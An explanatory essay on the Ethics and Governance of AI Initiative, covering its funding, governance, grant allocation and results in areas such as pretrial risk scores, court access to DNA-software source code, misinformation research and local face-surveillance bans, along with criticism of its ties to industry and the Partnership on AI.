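# The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative: its theory of change and its place in the AI ethics field

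## What was the Initiative, and how was it supposed to change AI?

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was a philanthropic fund and research programme that ran from January 2017 to 2022. It paid universities, advocacy groups, newsrooms and small technology organisations to study how artificial intelligence affects people, and to press for better rules and designs. Its donors launched it as the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Two academic centres hosted it and received most of its money: the MIT Media Lab, which builds and studies new technology, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, whose scholars work on the law and politics of the internet. The founders called them the "anchor institutions". The Initiative stated on its website that its purpose was to ensure that automation and machine learning "vindicate social values of fairness, human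 autonomy, and justice".

Much of what outsiders can learn about how the Initiative worked comes from a 2022 evaluation by Etulain, Barry and Horváth of Caribou Digital, a research and advisory firm. The Miami Foundation, which administered the fund, commissioned the evaluation. The evaluators relied heavily on what grantees wrote and told them, which weakens their findings about results more than their account of committees and sums of money.

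### Donors and governance

The fund totaled $27 million, according to the launch statement of 10 January 2017 (Omidyar Network, 2017). Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock Partners, committed $10 million. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, committed the same amount. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and the arts, committed $5 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and Jim Pallotta, founder of the Raptor Group, each committed $1 million.

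Etulain and colleagues give the total as $26 million because their list omits Pallotta's $1 million. It gives the same sums for the other four donors, though it credits the Omidyar share to Luminate, which The Omidyar Group founded. It is unclear whether Pallotta withdrew or the evaluators overlooked him. He was still listed as a donor in July 2017, in the MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, but by March 2019 he was not among the funders thanked in the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge*. The $27 million was a sum of commitments, and the Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *The Miami Foundation* (2017), shows that its $1 million was awarded on 7 August, seven months after the launch.

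The Miami Foundation handled the accounts and paperwork. At first, a governing board formed by the three largest donors and the two anchors decided on grants. The Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* names eight principals. Four worked at the anchors (Joi Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi at the Media Lab, Urs Gasser and Jonathan Zittrain at Berkman Klein) and three represented donors. Only Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, came from neither group. The centres that stood to receive most of the money therefore had a large say in how to divide it.

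A Steering Committee followed in October 2017, with 18 members, six of whom could vote. It advised on grantees and hired a director, Tim Hwang, who had spent the previous two years working on AI policy at Google. Before the committee was formed, the Initiative had committed $7.6 million, close to a third of the total it would award.

### The founders' diagnosis

The founders believed that too narrow a group of people was shaping AI. In the launch statement, they argued that social scientists, philosophers, faith leaders, economists and lawyers should help develop it alongside engineers and corporations. Alberto Ibargüen, Knight's president, said that "even algorithms have parents and those parents have values". Hoffman worried that the data and code behind decisions in health care or criminal justice can be largely invisible. Zittrain saw a common thread in "a shift of reasoning and judgment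 away from people". He thought this shift was sometimes welcome but sometimes dangerous, because it can separate large decisions from anyone who understands them or answers for them.

In a joint proposal of April 2017, which Etulain and colleagues quote, Berkman Klein and the Media Lab identified two problems. The first was a "disconnect" between the experts who know how to design AI systems and the people who understand the social, ethical and legal consequences. The second was an "information asymmetry" between a small group of AI experts and the very large population that these systems affect, which knows little about them. Mixed research teams, fellowships and conferences can address the first problem by bringing computer scientists and lawyers together, but the second requires journalism, teaching and campaigns to reach the public.

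The most contestable part of the diagnosis is that it treats both as problems of knowledge. A sceptic could reply that companies often understand the harm their products do and keep selling them because they are profitable. If so, introducing engineers to ethicists will change little, and the money should go to litigators and campaigners. In practice, the Initiative went beyond its proposal and funded some of these too, including the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that files briefs in court cases.

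Hwang made the case in more economic terms. He told VentureBeat in late 2017 that a lot of money was going into AI, so the fund was asking what would get "systematically underinvested in to public detriment". One of his examples was criminal justice, where vendors were selling risk scores to the authorities and few people were building tools to audit them. Another was privacy, particularly federated learning, which trains a model while much of the personal data stays on people's own devices. On this view, the grants were supposed to fund work that the market would neglect, regardless of what engineers knew.

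### Why courts, news and cars

Several events in 2016 illustrated the diagnosis. In May the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", which found racial bias in the risk scores used in American criminal justice. That summer the public learned of the first fatal crash of a car driving on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Misinformation spread on social media around the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election. Meanwhile, large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI to develop good practice for the industry. Martin Tisné of Luminate later told the evaluators that AI ethics in 2016 was "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all".

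At the launch, the founders offered only broad themes, such as "ethical design" and "expanding the table". Six months later, on 10 July 2017, Omidyar Network (2017) announced the first grants. By then the founders had settled on three areas of work, which the MIT Media Lab listed as media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. Each area matched a topic in the news the year before. All three shared two concerns, the global governance of AI and the danger that automated systems reinforce bias against groups that institutions already serve badly.

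The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's website later listed the fields as "AI and Justice", "Information Quality" and "Autonomy and Interaction". The justice field now covered the use of automated systems anywhere in public administration, with the criminal courts as an example. Self-driving cars, previously a field of their own, became an example of a wider question about what moral intuitions people bring to machines that act by themselves and how designers might build those intuitions in. The Media Lab already ran a project on this question, the Moral Machine, an online platform where visitors chose whether a self-driving car should save its passengers or pedestrians when it could not save both. It had collected 2.5 million responses by the time the fund opened.

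The Initiative kept its preference for near-term harms. It described its fields as among the most impactful "near-term arenas" in which people were deploying machine learning. Other donors in those years funded work on existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Near-term harms were practical to study and act on. For example, a researcher can examine a risk score that a court already uses, talk to the defendants it affects, and take the results to a legislature with the authority to restrict it. The Initiative also funded some work outside its three fields. It gave $280,685 to a Harvard programme on international law and armed conflict for work on algorithms in war, and $250,000 to the think tank New America for translation and analysis of Chinese technology policy.

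### From grants to better AI

A theory of change explains, step by step, how a programme's spending should lead to its intended results. The Initiative had no explicit theory of change. As the funding neared its end, Etulain and colleagues drew one up and assessed the Initiative under four headings taken from it: whether its outputs were relevant to their audiences, whether officials and companies became better informed, whether policy and practice changed, and whether a community of researchers and practitioners grew up around the subject. The chain below is a reconstruction from those headings and includes the assumption that each step needs.

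For example, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $300,000 to research pretrial risk assessment, the use of a statistical score to help decide whether an accused person waits for trial in jail or at home. The grant first has to produce something useful. That assumes the researchers choose a question that courts and legislators actually face and answer it before the decision is made. Many academic papers do neither. The evaluators treat this step as critical because an output that its audience finds irrelevant has no further effect.

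Next, someone with influence over the scores, such as a legislator's aide or a manager at the company that sells them, has to learn about the research. This assumes that such people are reachable and have not already made up their minds. A public body holds hearings and takes evidence, but a company has no duty to meet critics or tell them whether it took their advice.

The informed person then has to act. The chain depends most on this step, because the step assumes that ignorance was the obstacle. A county that bought a risk score to empty its jail cheaply may fully understand a paper on the score's errors and keep using it. A platform whose revenue depends on misleading posts may do the same. Knowledge changes what such actors do only if it comes with something else, such as a court ruling, a vote or public embarrassment.

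The evaluators list the research community last, but it does not result from changes in policy. It fits better at the start of the chain, because it supplies the people who will do the next study, advise the next committee or take a job in a government or a company. This assumes that the people the grants brought together would keep working together after the grants ended.

None of the four headings covers what happens to the people the systems assess. A legislature can amend its law on pretrial scores while judges go on jailing the same defendants. The Initiative could therefore have succeeded under all four headings without showing that anyone was treated more fairly, which was its stated aim.

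People close to the Initiative did have working ideas about how change happens. Zittrain told the evaluators that his centre's theory sometimes concentrated on "the microcosm": pilot projects and city purchasing decisions, where officials make policy without quite noticing. Other interviewees compared the grants to a series of bets on different approaches, made to find out which would work. That is a reasonable defence of variety in a young field, but funders can learn from such bets only if they decide beforehand what counts as success, and the Initiative did not. A theory that evaluators infer at the end is also likely to fit whatever the grantees did. Etulain and colleagues therefore advise future funders to agree on a theory of change, and on a small set of measures, before the work begins.

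### Where the money went

The fund made grants by three routes. The sums below come from the 2022 evaluation and add up exactly to its total. The shares and averages are calculated from those sums.

| Route | Awards | Amount | Share | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the anchor institutions | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62.1% | $2.9 million |
| Grants found through personal networks | 29 | $8,093,448 | 34.7% | $279,000 |
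| AI and the News open call | 7 | $750,000 | 3.2% | $107,000 |
| Total | 41 | $23,325,884 | 100% | $569,000 |

Berkman Klein received $8,314,773 in three annual grants for 2017 to 2019, and the Media Lab received $6,167,663 in two annual grants for 2017 and 2018. They spent the money on both new and existing projects of their own.

The network grants went to outside organisations that Hwang or the anchors already knew. The first seven grants, made in July 2017, totalled $1.7 million. Recipients included AI Now, a research group in New York; Access Now, a digital rights organisation; and FAT ML, a series of meetings on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning.

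At the launch, the Knight Foundation told applicants that no open call was planned, but the Initiative later opened one in September 2018, on AI and the news. It received more than 500 applications and chose seven winners the following March. The winners included Tattle, which was building a tool for fact-checkers to use against misinformation on WhatsApp in India, and a team at the Rochester Institute of Technology working on detecting faked video and audio.

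According to the evaluators, the selection process was supposed to reflect a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions, little formal procedure, and the freedom to respond to openings as they appeared. This suited organisations that did not exist yet, such as The Markup, a newsroom that investigates how powerful institutions use technology. Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson, two of the reporters behind "Machine Bias", left ProPublica and founded it with Sue Gardner, a former head of the Wikimedia Foundation. The Initiative gave The Markup $750,000 in seed money, as much as the seven winners of the open call received in total.

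Etulain and colleagues list two network grants for COGSEC, a conference on countering online influence operations, one to the University of Texas at Austin and one to Hwang himself. They put each grant at $400,000, but their total for all the network grants leaves only $459,897 for these two once the other 27 are subtracted. The conference took place online on 4 and 5 March 2021, according to the Strauss Center's *The Cognitive Security Conference (COGSEC)* (2021). The evaluators' list does not date Hwang's grant, so it does not show whether the Initiative made it before or after he stepped down as director. Poynter (2019), the journalism institute, quoted him as director on 12 March 2019, and UT Austin's *AI Is Tricky* (2019), an interview with him dated 24 September, introduced him as the former director.

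Choosing grantees quickly from among acquaintances made the group less diverse. Universities made up 46% of the grantees and received 80% of the money. Six of the 39 grantees, or 15%, were based outside the United States, with two each in South America, Britain and Asia. That count is probably a little low, because it includes no grantees in Canada, although the University of Regina received $275,000. Etulain and colleagues conclude that the Initiative "could have done more", given its international ambitions.

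Haste explains only part of this. Universities received 80% of the money, but 62% went to the anchors, which the founders had chosen before any selection began. Universities received a little under half of the remaining $8.8 million. But the network grants often went to organisations with ties to the anchors. Five other Harvard programmes received about $1.3 million, bringing the combined share of Harvard and MIT to 68% of all the money. Digital Asia Hub in Hong Kong, one of the two Asian grantees, had started inside Berkman Klein.

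The open call is the closest available comparison. The Initiative reported that half of the applications came from outside the United States. So did two of the seven winners, Tattle and the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado. Seven grants in one field are limited evidence, but they suggest that good candidates existed outside the founders' networks and would apply if invited. The evaluators recommend that future funders survey a field before choosing grantees, and consider capping the number of grants to any one kind of organisation or country.

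## What did the grants achieve?

For their 2022 evaluation, Etulain and colleagues read more than 200 documents, including the grantees' proposals, accounts and final reports. They asked for 37 interviews and got 30, of which 25 were with grantees, three with the anchor institutions and two with outside organisations that knew the Initiative. They also sent a survey to 37 of the 39 grantees, and eight replied.

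Almost everyone the evaluators heard from had received money from the fund. Grantees know best what they did, but they are badly placed to judge whether a company or a legislature would have acted without them, and they have an interest in thinking that it would not. The evaluators also had no comparison group. They could have drawn one from the more than 490 applicants rejected in the open call. Following the strongest of these would have given some idea of what the grants added. The evaluation may also have understated some of the grants' effects. Grantees said that technology companies seldom admit to taking advice, and that confidentiality agreements sometimes kept grantees from describing changes they had helped to bring about.

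### From publications to policy

The grantees produced more than 250 publications and built or improved 21 software products. The evaluators counted citations for a random sample of 45 academic pieces. The counts ranged from zero to 985; 31% of the pieces had five or fewer citations, and 33% had 100 or more. The evaluators gave no figure for comparable papers, so this record is hard to judge. Citations also measure what other academics read, but the founders wanted to reach courts, companies and the public.

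Fourteen grantees gave examples of informing officials or companies. The examples the evaluators counted ranged from testimony before Congress to a footnote in a government report. Ten grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. Seven grantees, which had received a total of $1,367,188 (6% of the money), reported only outputs.

The figure of ten needs the most care. Etulain and colleagues treat it as "roughly 1 in 4 grantees catalyzing change", but a grantee could be counted by naming a change and claiming some part in it, so each claim has to be assessed separately. Mozilla, for example, listed Twitter's and Pinterest's bans on political advertising among the changes its fellows had contributed to, while conceding that direct attribution was difficult.

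### Pretrial risk scores

In criminal justice, the anchors did their own research and lobbied legislators. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) argued that the debate over risk scores had started from the wrong question. Critics and defenders disagreed about whether the scores were accurate, and equally accurate for black and white defendants, but both assumed that the purpose of a score is to predict. Most scores come from regression, a statistical method that finds which characteristics go along with an outcome, whether or not they cause it. A judge can therefore use such a score to decide whom not to release, but can learn very little from it about what would make a release successful.

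Suppose a court releases 1,000 people before trial (the numbers are invented). A risk score labels 200 of them high risk, and 60 of those miss a hearing, as do 80 of the other 800. The score is informative because 30% of the high-risk group miss hearings, compared with 10% of the rest. But if judges jail all 200, they prevent 60 missed hearings and also jail 140 people who would have attended.

Now suppose the court picks half of the 200 at random and sends them text reminders. Of the 100 who get reminders, 18 miss a hearing, compared with 30 of the 100 who don't. Because the court chose who got reminders at random, it can attribute the difference to the reminders, which cut missed hearings by two-fifths. If they worked equally well for everyone, reminding all 1,000 people would prevent 56 missed hearings, nearly as many as jailing 200 people would prevent, without jailing anyone. The score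 could not have shown this, because it does not distinguish people who forget from people who flee.

Mistaking a correlation for a cause can also direct help at the wrong problem. Barabas and colleagues borrow an example from Prins and Reich. Intensive policing increases re-arrests and makes people resent the police. Resentment therefore predicts re-arrest, so a court might order therapy for it. The re-arrests would continue, because the policing was causing both.

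One objection is that a judge has to decide about one defendant today, while an experiment takes months and yields an average for a group. A court might also want a score to decide who needs more help than a text message. The argument is therefore stronger against using scores to justify detention than against using scores at all. The paper partly allows for this, since it still supports using machine learning to find patterns worth testing. It also cites a survey in which only 16% of criminal justice interventions had undergone a randomised test, so most of the evidence it recommends to courts did not yet exist.

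All five authors also made a related case to the Massachusetts legislature a few weeks before they released the paper. On 27 October 2017 the state Senate passed a bill requiring pretrial officials to create or choose a risk assessment tool. Thirteen days later eleven Harvard and MIT researchers, including these five, urged legislators to study the tools before requiring them, in *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017). They accepted that such tools "may have a place" in criminal justice, but asked for testing on local data, regular checks of error rates by race and gender, separate scores for separate risks, and public scrutiny of anything the state bought from a private vendor.

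The Act that passed in April 2018 set up a commission to evaluate risk assessment, among other questions about bail. Etulain and colleagues report that legislators changed the bill in line with the anchors' recommendations, and the timing is consistent with their account. Their evidence that the letter caused the change is weaker, because it comes only from the anchors' own reports and an interview with Joi Ito, who had signed the letter. The House was still considering its own legislation when the letter arrived, so other people also had a chance to influence the result.

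By the summer of 2019, several of the signatories had hardened their position. Barabas, Benjamin, Bowers and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* that the technical problems "cannot be resolved" and that courts should turn to other reforms. Eighteen researchers signed the version that went to a court commission in Illinois, while the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of the same title (2019) gave the number as 27. The statement came too late to influence the 2018 Act.

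Its most striking figures concern the Public Safety Assessment, a widely discussed pretrial tool. In the data used to build it, 92% of the people flagged for violence were not arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial, compared with 98% of those not flagged. The signatories concluded that a judge who sees a flag is likely to overestimate the danger. But the same figures mean that flagged people were arrested for violence four times as often as the others, at 8% versus 2%. *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, an article in Law360, gave critics a similar reply, arguing that the tools estimate relative risk and that researchers judge them by how well they rank people. Both points can be true, but statistics cannot settle whether a court may jail 92 people who would not be arrested for violence in order to hold eight who would. The ranking may also be distorted,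 because arrests partly reflect where police look and whom they stop.

The Massachusetts bail reform commission's *Final Report of the Special Commission* (2019) did not recommend risk assessment tools "at this time". Some of its reasons match the researchers', such as bias in arrest data and vendors' secrecy about their methods. One of the two experts who advised it on the subject, Colin Doyle of Harvard Law School, had signed the 2019 statement. Other reasons were specific to Massachusetts, and they made the case for a risk score weak there whatever the researchers said. Judges were detaining only about 9% of defendants before trial, and 86% of those released attended every hearing. State law also forbids judges to consider dangerousness when they set bail, so they could not use much of what the tools predict.

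Keeping the scores out did not change much for defendants. In August 2017 the state's highest court told judges to consider what a defendant can afford, a rule the 2018 Act largely wrote into law. The commission compared the 17 months before and after that ruling. The share of defendants held because they had not paid bail fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, but the share held without bail rose from 3.0% to 3.7%. Atara Rich-Shea, who ran the Massachusetts Bail Fund and sat on the commission, welcomed the decision on risk tools. But she told WGBH that the hoped-for shift in culture "did not happen in the courts" (*State Commission Recommends Keeping Cash Bail in Massachusetts, at Least for Now*, 2020). The commission did recommend one intervention of the kind the researchers favoured, reminding defendants of court dates by text message and automated call, according to its co-chair, Friedman, in *Massachusetts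 bail reform commission issues final report*.

### Source code in court

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which received $235,000, supported defendants who wanted to examine the software used against them. Etulain and colleagues credit the EFF with two legal precedents. They wrongly describe the first, *State v. Pickett*, as a ruling "in favor of reversing the use of AI to imprison".

Corey Pickett was awaiting trial for a murder in Jersey City. Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA and estimates how much better a mixture fits the suspect than an unrelated person. The trial judge refused to let the defence see the source code. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey overturned that refusal in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It gave the defence access under a protective order, so that a defence expert could test the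 program before the trial judge decided whether to admit the results. It did not exclude the DNA evidence or release anyone. EFF had filed a joint brief with the New Jersey branch of the ACLU. The Innocence Project and several others also filed briefs.

It was still a win for the defence. The appeal judges pointed out that outside reviewers had found serious faults in two similar programs once they could read the code. Until then, defence teams had tried 20 times in recent years to get TrueAllele's code and failed, according to the vendor's count in The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). Twenty-three days after *Pickett*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania followed its reasoning and ordered disclosure in *United States v. Ellis* (2021), where EFF had also filed a brief.

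The evaluators did not expect the Initiative's legal reforms to be reversed soon. In March 2026, however, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit accepted TrueAllele as reliable enough for trial in *United States v. Anderson* (2026). The National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026) reports that the judges also rejected the defendant's demand for the source code because they thought existing tests were sufficient, citing 42 validation studies and a false-positive rate of 0.005%. The Third Circuit hears appeals from the court that decided *Ellis*, so federal defendants in that court will now find it harder to get the code. *Anderson* does not bind New Jersey's state courts on the question that *Pickett* answered.

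### Why people share false news

The University of Regina in Canada received $275,000 for experiments on misinformation. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) first found that whether a headline was true had a large effect on whether people judged it accurate, but little effect on whether they said they would share it. Yet most participants said it was important to share only accurate news.

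The researchers attributed this to inattention. People on social media may be thinking about whether a post will amuse or please their friends, and not about whether it is true. Only about 16% of shares of false headlines came from people who knew the headline was false. The rest came from people who believed it or had not stopped to consider whether it was true.

The team tested this explanation in four survey experiments and a field experiment on Twitter. They drew some people's attention to accuracy, for example by asking them to judge a single headline, and then compared what they shared with what unprompted people shared. The prompt improved the quality of the news people shared. Such prompts appeal to platforms because they are cheap and don't require the company to rule on what is true. But a prompt cannot help much when someone believes a falsehood or wants to spread it, and people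 who see the same prompt every day may start to ignore it.

Gordon Pennycook told the evaluators that the dozen or so papers from the grant had received well over 2,000 citations. The effect on platforms is harder to establish. Pennycook's team was testing accuracy prompts with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and had advised TikTok on an experiment, but TikTok never told the researchers the results. Etulain and colleagues count the work with Jigsaw among changes in company practice, although the prompts were only being tested.

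J. Nathan Matias, whose project CivilServant ran experiments on online harassment, thought this kind of research appealed to companies because it estimated how much a particular step would reduce a problem. According to the project, the comment platform Disqus added features and sent advice to hundreds of thousands of websites based on CivilServant's research. Companies, which already run experiments on their users, thus seem to have been more receptive to the causal approach than the courts to which the anchors recommended it.

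### Local bans on face surveillance

The grant with the clearest link to a rule went to the Massachusetts branch of the ACLU. The branch received $500,000, about 2% of the Initiative's spending, and used part of it to hire Emiliano Falcon-Morano as policy counsel. He added technical and legal expertise to a campaign called "Press Pause on Face Surveillance", which opposed government use of software that identifies people by their faces. The ACLU requested public records and sued for them, published fact sheets, organised a week of action with students, and testified in favour of a state moratorium.

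Cities and towns then passed bans. Etulain and colleagues count eight, but the ACLU gave the number as seven in the survey reply they quote. Their summary also refers to a ban "in Massachusetts", although the bans were municipal. They report that the campaign led the state legislature to commission a study of whether to tighten the law. In October 2021, the Boston City Council voted unanimously for an ordinance that put the city's surveillance technology under council oversight. Etulain and colleagues list this as another success, but describe it as a civil rights "case" won at the council.

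The evidence for this campaign comes from the ACLU itself, and some of the bans might have passed without the new lawyer. Even so, the claim is more believable than most in the evaluation, because each step is visible: the grant paid a named person, he worked on a specific demand, and councils voted for it. The campaign also gave officials a text to vote on and constituents who cared how they voted, so it did not depend on officials changing course once they understood the technology.

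EFF worked similarly in New York, as part of a multi-year campaign for the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, which the city council passed in 2020. The law requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology and take public comments. This makes police use of the technology more visible but, unlike a ban, does not stop it.

### Bringing the disciplines together

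The founders also wanted engineers to work with lawyers and social scientists. One of the smaller grants probably did the most to bring them together. Cornell University received $166,714, or 0.7% of the total, for FAT ML, then a small annual workshop attached to the main machine learning conferences. The money helped the organisers turn it into a separate conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. Since 2020 it has been called ACM FAccT, short for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. *Interventions over Predictions* appeared in the proceedings of the first conference, held in New York in February 2018.

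Solon Barocas, one of the organisers, told the evaluators he knew "countless stories" of people from different disciplines who met at the conference and wrote a paper together for the following year. In their survey reply, the organisers said the conference had helped make the subject a legitimate area of research in technical fields that had not taken it very seriously before. They had planned to keep an annotated bibliography of the field, but gave up within the first year of the grant because there was too much to read. These are the organisers' own judgements, and interest in the subject was growing anyway. But the conference outlived the grant, which is better evidence than attendance at a one-off event.

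The anchors, which received $14.5 million, did less well at working together. They had promised a "common roof" for the field, and they ran some joint projects, including the pretrial research and Assembly, a programme that brought engineers from industry together with academics and regulators. But Etulain and colleagues found that the collaboration did not last and that nobody made an official effort to connect the Initiative's projects. One interviewee saw a "healthy field" in which computer science and social science had still not really joined. The evaluators cite a ranking that put Harvard first and MIT third among academic institutions in AI as evidence of the anchors' leadership. But the ranking measured their share of AI articles in general, so it is weak evidence of leadership in ethics or of collaboration.

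Different incentives may explain much of this. A researcher who wants to publish at FAccT has a yearly deadline, reviewers from other fields, and a publication at the end. The anchor institutions had separate grants for their own projects, and the Media Lab's grant ended a year before Berkman Klein's, so even a successful partnership would soon have needed new funding.

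## Was it a counterweight to the technology industry?

Etulain and colleagues also describe the Initiative as a counterweight to the resources and priorities of the technology industry. A counterweight here means public-interest money, expertise and advocacy that offset companies' influence over AI research and policy. A fund can succeed at one of these without the others. For example, it might train independent experts without changing any law, or help win a ban with very little money.

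At the launch, the founders promised independence from the technology industry but not opposition to it. The Knight Foundation said that basing the work at two universities would bring together voices in a way that "might not be possible with industry-driven or other efforts". But it also listed the industry-founded Partnership on AI among the groups that had made important contributions, and it hoped to collaborate with many of them. Etulain and colleagues report that acting as a counterweight was part of the original vision, but their evidence is interviews from about five years after the launch.

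### Money and expertise

The Initiative awarded $23.3 million over five years, or about $4.7 million a year. In 2014, Google paid about $500 million for one AI company, DeepMind. The DeepMind figure comes from Rodrigo Ochigame, a former Media Lab researcher who attacked the Initiative in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019). The evaluators accept that donors will never match what companies or major governments spend on AI.

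The Initiative's funding was closer in size to what companies spent on ethics. According to Ochigame, Facebook gave $7.5 million to an AI ethics centre in Munich in January 2019, and two months later Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness with the US National Science Foundation. The Initiative was working on that scale two years earlier. It could therefore influence which questions academics asked, but little of what companies built.

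Expertise was a harder problem. Zittrain told the evaluators that advances in AI would come from "whoever has the data or the most PhDs", and that large companies supported more PhDs on similar topics than universities did. The Initiative could do little about data, but it paid for fellowships and research. Some of the people it supported later worked for governments, and others joined companies such as Google and Facebook. Facebook hired one Princeton staff member to keep exploring topics from workshops the Initiative had funded.

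Etulain and colleagues regard moves in both directions as consistent with the Initiative's goals, because they put informed people inside powerful institutions. This is reasonable if the goal is better-informed companies, but less persuasive as evidence that the Initiative was a counterweight. A researcher who joins Facebook may improve its products but can no longer freely criticise them in public. The evaluators don't say how many people moved each way.

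The anchor institutions also advised companies directly. In 2018, people from these institutions attended a dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and gave him their views on AI and content moderation before congressional testimony. Few academics have such access, but it made them advisers to the company. Other grantees advised the company's overseers. Joan Donovan of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, for example, briefed members of Congress on manipulated video and trained their staff.

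### Ochigame's argument

Ochigame's criticism is about influence over rules. Ochigame begins with the scandals of 2018, when journalists reported that Google was working on software for the Pentagon, that Amazon was selling face recognition to the police, and that a political firm had taken the data of more than 50 million Facebook users. Technology workers and grassroots campaigns demanded legal limits. Companies responded with ethical principles and software that checks other software for bias, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360.

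Ochigame then distinguishes three ways to regulate a technology:

- **No binding rules.** Companies follow ethical principles of their own choosing.
- **Mild regulation.** The law encourages or requires technical adjustments that do not cut much into profits, such as testing face recognition for bias.
- **Restrictive regulation.** The law limits the use of the technology or bans it.

Companies tend to support the first two and oppose restriction. Large firms may even prefer mild rules to none, because they can afford compliance teams more easily than smaller rivals. Ochigame's example is face recognition. While San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville passed bans, Microsoft lobbied for milder laws, most notably in Washington state.

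Companies often cited university research on fairness, some of it funded by the Initiative, when they announced their principles and tools. Ochigame concludes that most well-funded work on "ethical AI" fitted the industry's agenda, whatever the researchers intended. This argument requires only that money went more readily to research on adjusting technologies than to work on restricting them, not that any donor dictated a finding.

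Some of the evidence is personal and financial ties. Tim Hwang, the Initiative's first director, had been Google's global public policy lead on AI (Just Security, *Tim Hwang*). Reid Hoffman, one of the Initiative's donors, sat on Microsoft's board. Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored the conference now called FAccT, which the Initiative had also funded. These ties show that the industry had opportunities to influence the Initiative, but not that it used them. No technology company was a donor, although the two largest donors, Hoffman and Omidyar, had made their fortunes in technology. The Intercept, which attacked the Initiative, disclosed that it also receives funding from Omidyar.

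### The dispute over the Partnership on AI

Ochigame's most detailed evidence comes from inside the Media Lab, which belonged to the Partnership on AI. California had passed S.B. 10, a law replacing cash bail with pretrial risk assessment, and the state's Judicial Council was writing rules to carry it out. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council.

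Ochigame and three colleagues objected. Their research had led them to oppose risk scores altogether, but the draft treated the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. One colleague warned Ito of a "risk of legitimation", meaning that universities and non-profits would lend credibility to an industry-led effort. Another wrote that none of them had any power in the Partnership, and the group urged Ito to leave it.

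Ito shared some of their concerns. He told David Siegel, a hedge fund billionaire, that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say" against risk scores. But the Media Lab stayed in the Partnership. Ochigame thinks this was because such alliances were convenient, and notes that Ito had described Siegel as a potential funder.

The final text was tougher than Ochigame's account suggests. Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019) advised policymakers either to avoid risk assessments altogether in decisions to incarcerate or to find ways to meet ten requirements first. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, said he knew of no American jurisdiction that came close to meeting them. Ochigame quotes a weaker passage about people's right to an individual hearing and leaves out the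 advice to avoid the tools.

Still, the option of fixing the tools rather than avoiding them let their supporters accept criticism without giving them up. In its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that had helped lead the introduction of pretrial risk assessments, agreed with the report's principles but continued to defend validated tools. This is close to what the Media Lab researchers had feared.

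However, asking for better rules was not in itself a sign of industry influence. In Upturn's *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), seven organisations, including the Initiative's grantee AI Now, asked the Judicial Council for substantial changes. EFF, another grantee, asked for "meaningful restrictions" on the tools. The legislature had already passed the law, so the council could change only the details of the rules.

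Pretrial scores are also a weak test of whether companies were protecting their profits, because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the Partnership's major companies sold them. Face recognition is a better test, since Amazon and Microsoft did sell it, and the Partnership took no position on it.

This was one reason Access Now, one of the Initiative's grantees, left the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" there and that it had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes. Access Now wanted a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance and recognised that the Partnership would not support one.

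In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership's programmes were only two years old. She said member companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of its work. She mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect faked video, but declined to name the companies involved in the Partnership's work on fairness.

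A year earlier, in VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI's Terah Lyons talks ethics washing, moonshots, and power*, Lyons had admitted that people might see the Partnership as "a fig leaf for industry". She answered that AI researchers had founded it, rather than the companies' communications departments, and that companies could not veto work that made them look bad. The 2019 report supports her claim about the veto, but a member doesn't need one if the organisation avoids taking a position on the member's most controversial product.

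The Partnership's finances leave room for the same doubt. According to its funding statement, *Transparency and Governance*, corporate members' main contributions are for general operations, not particular projects. This makes it harder for a company to pay for a specific conclusion, but it can still threaten to stop giving. In 2025 companies provided 53% of the Partnership's revenue and philanthropy provided the rest, according to the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Both anchor institutions were still partners, as were Omidyar Network and at least ten of the Initiative's other grantees.

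### Ito's resignation and the lack of a reply

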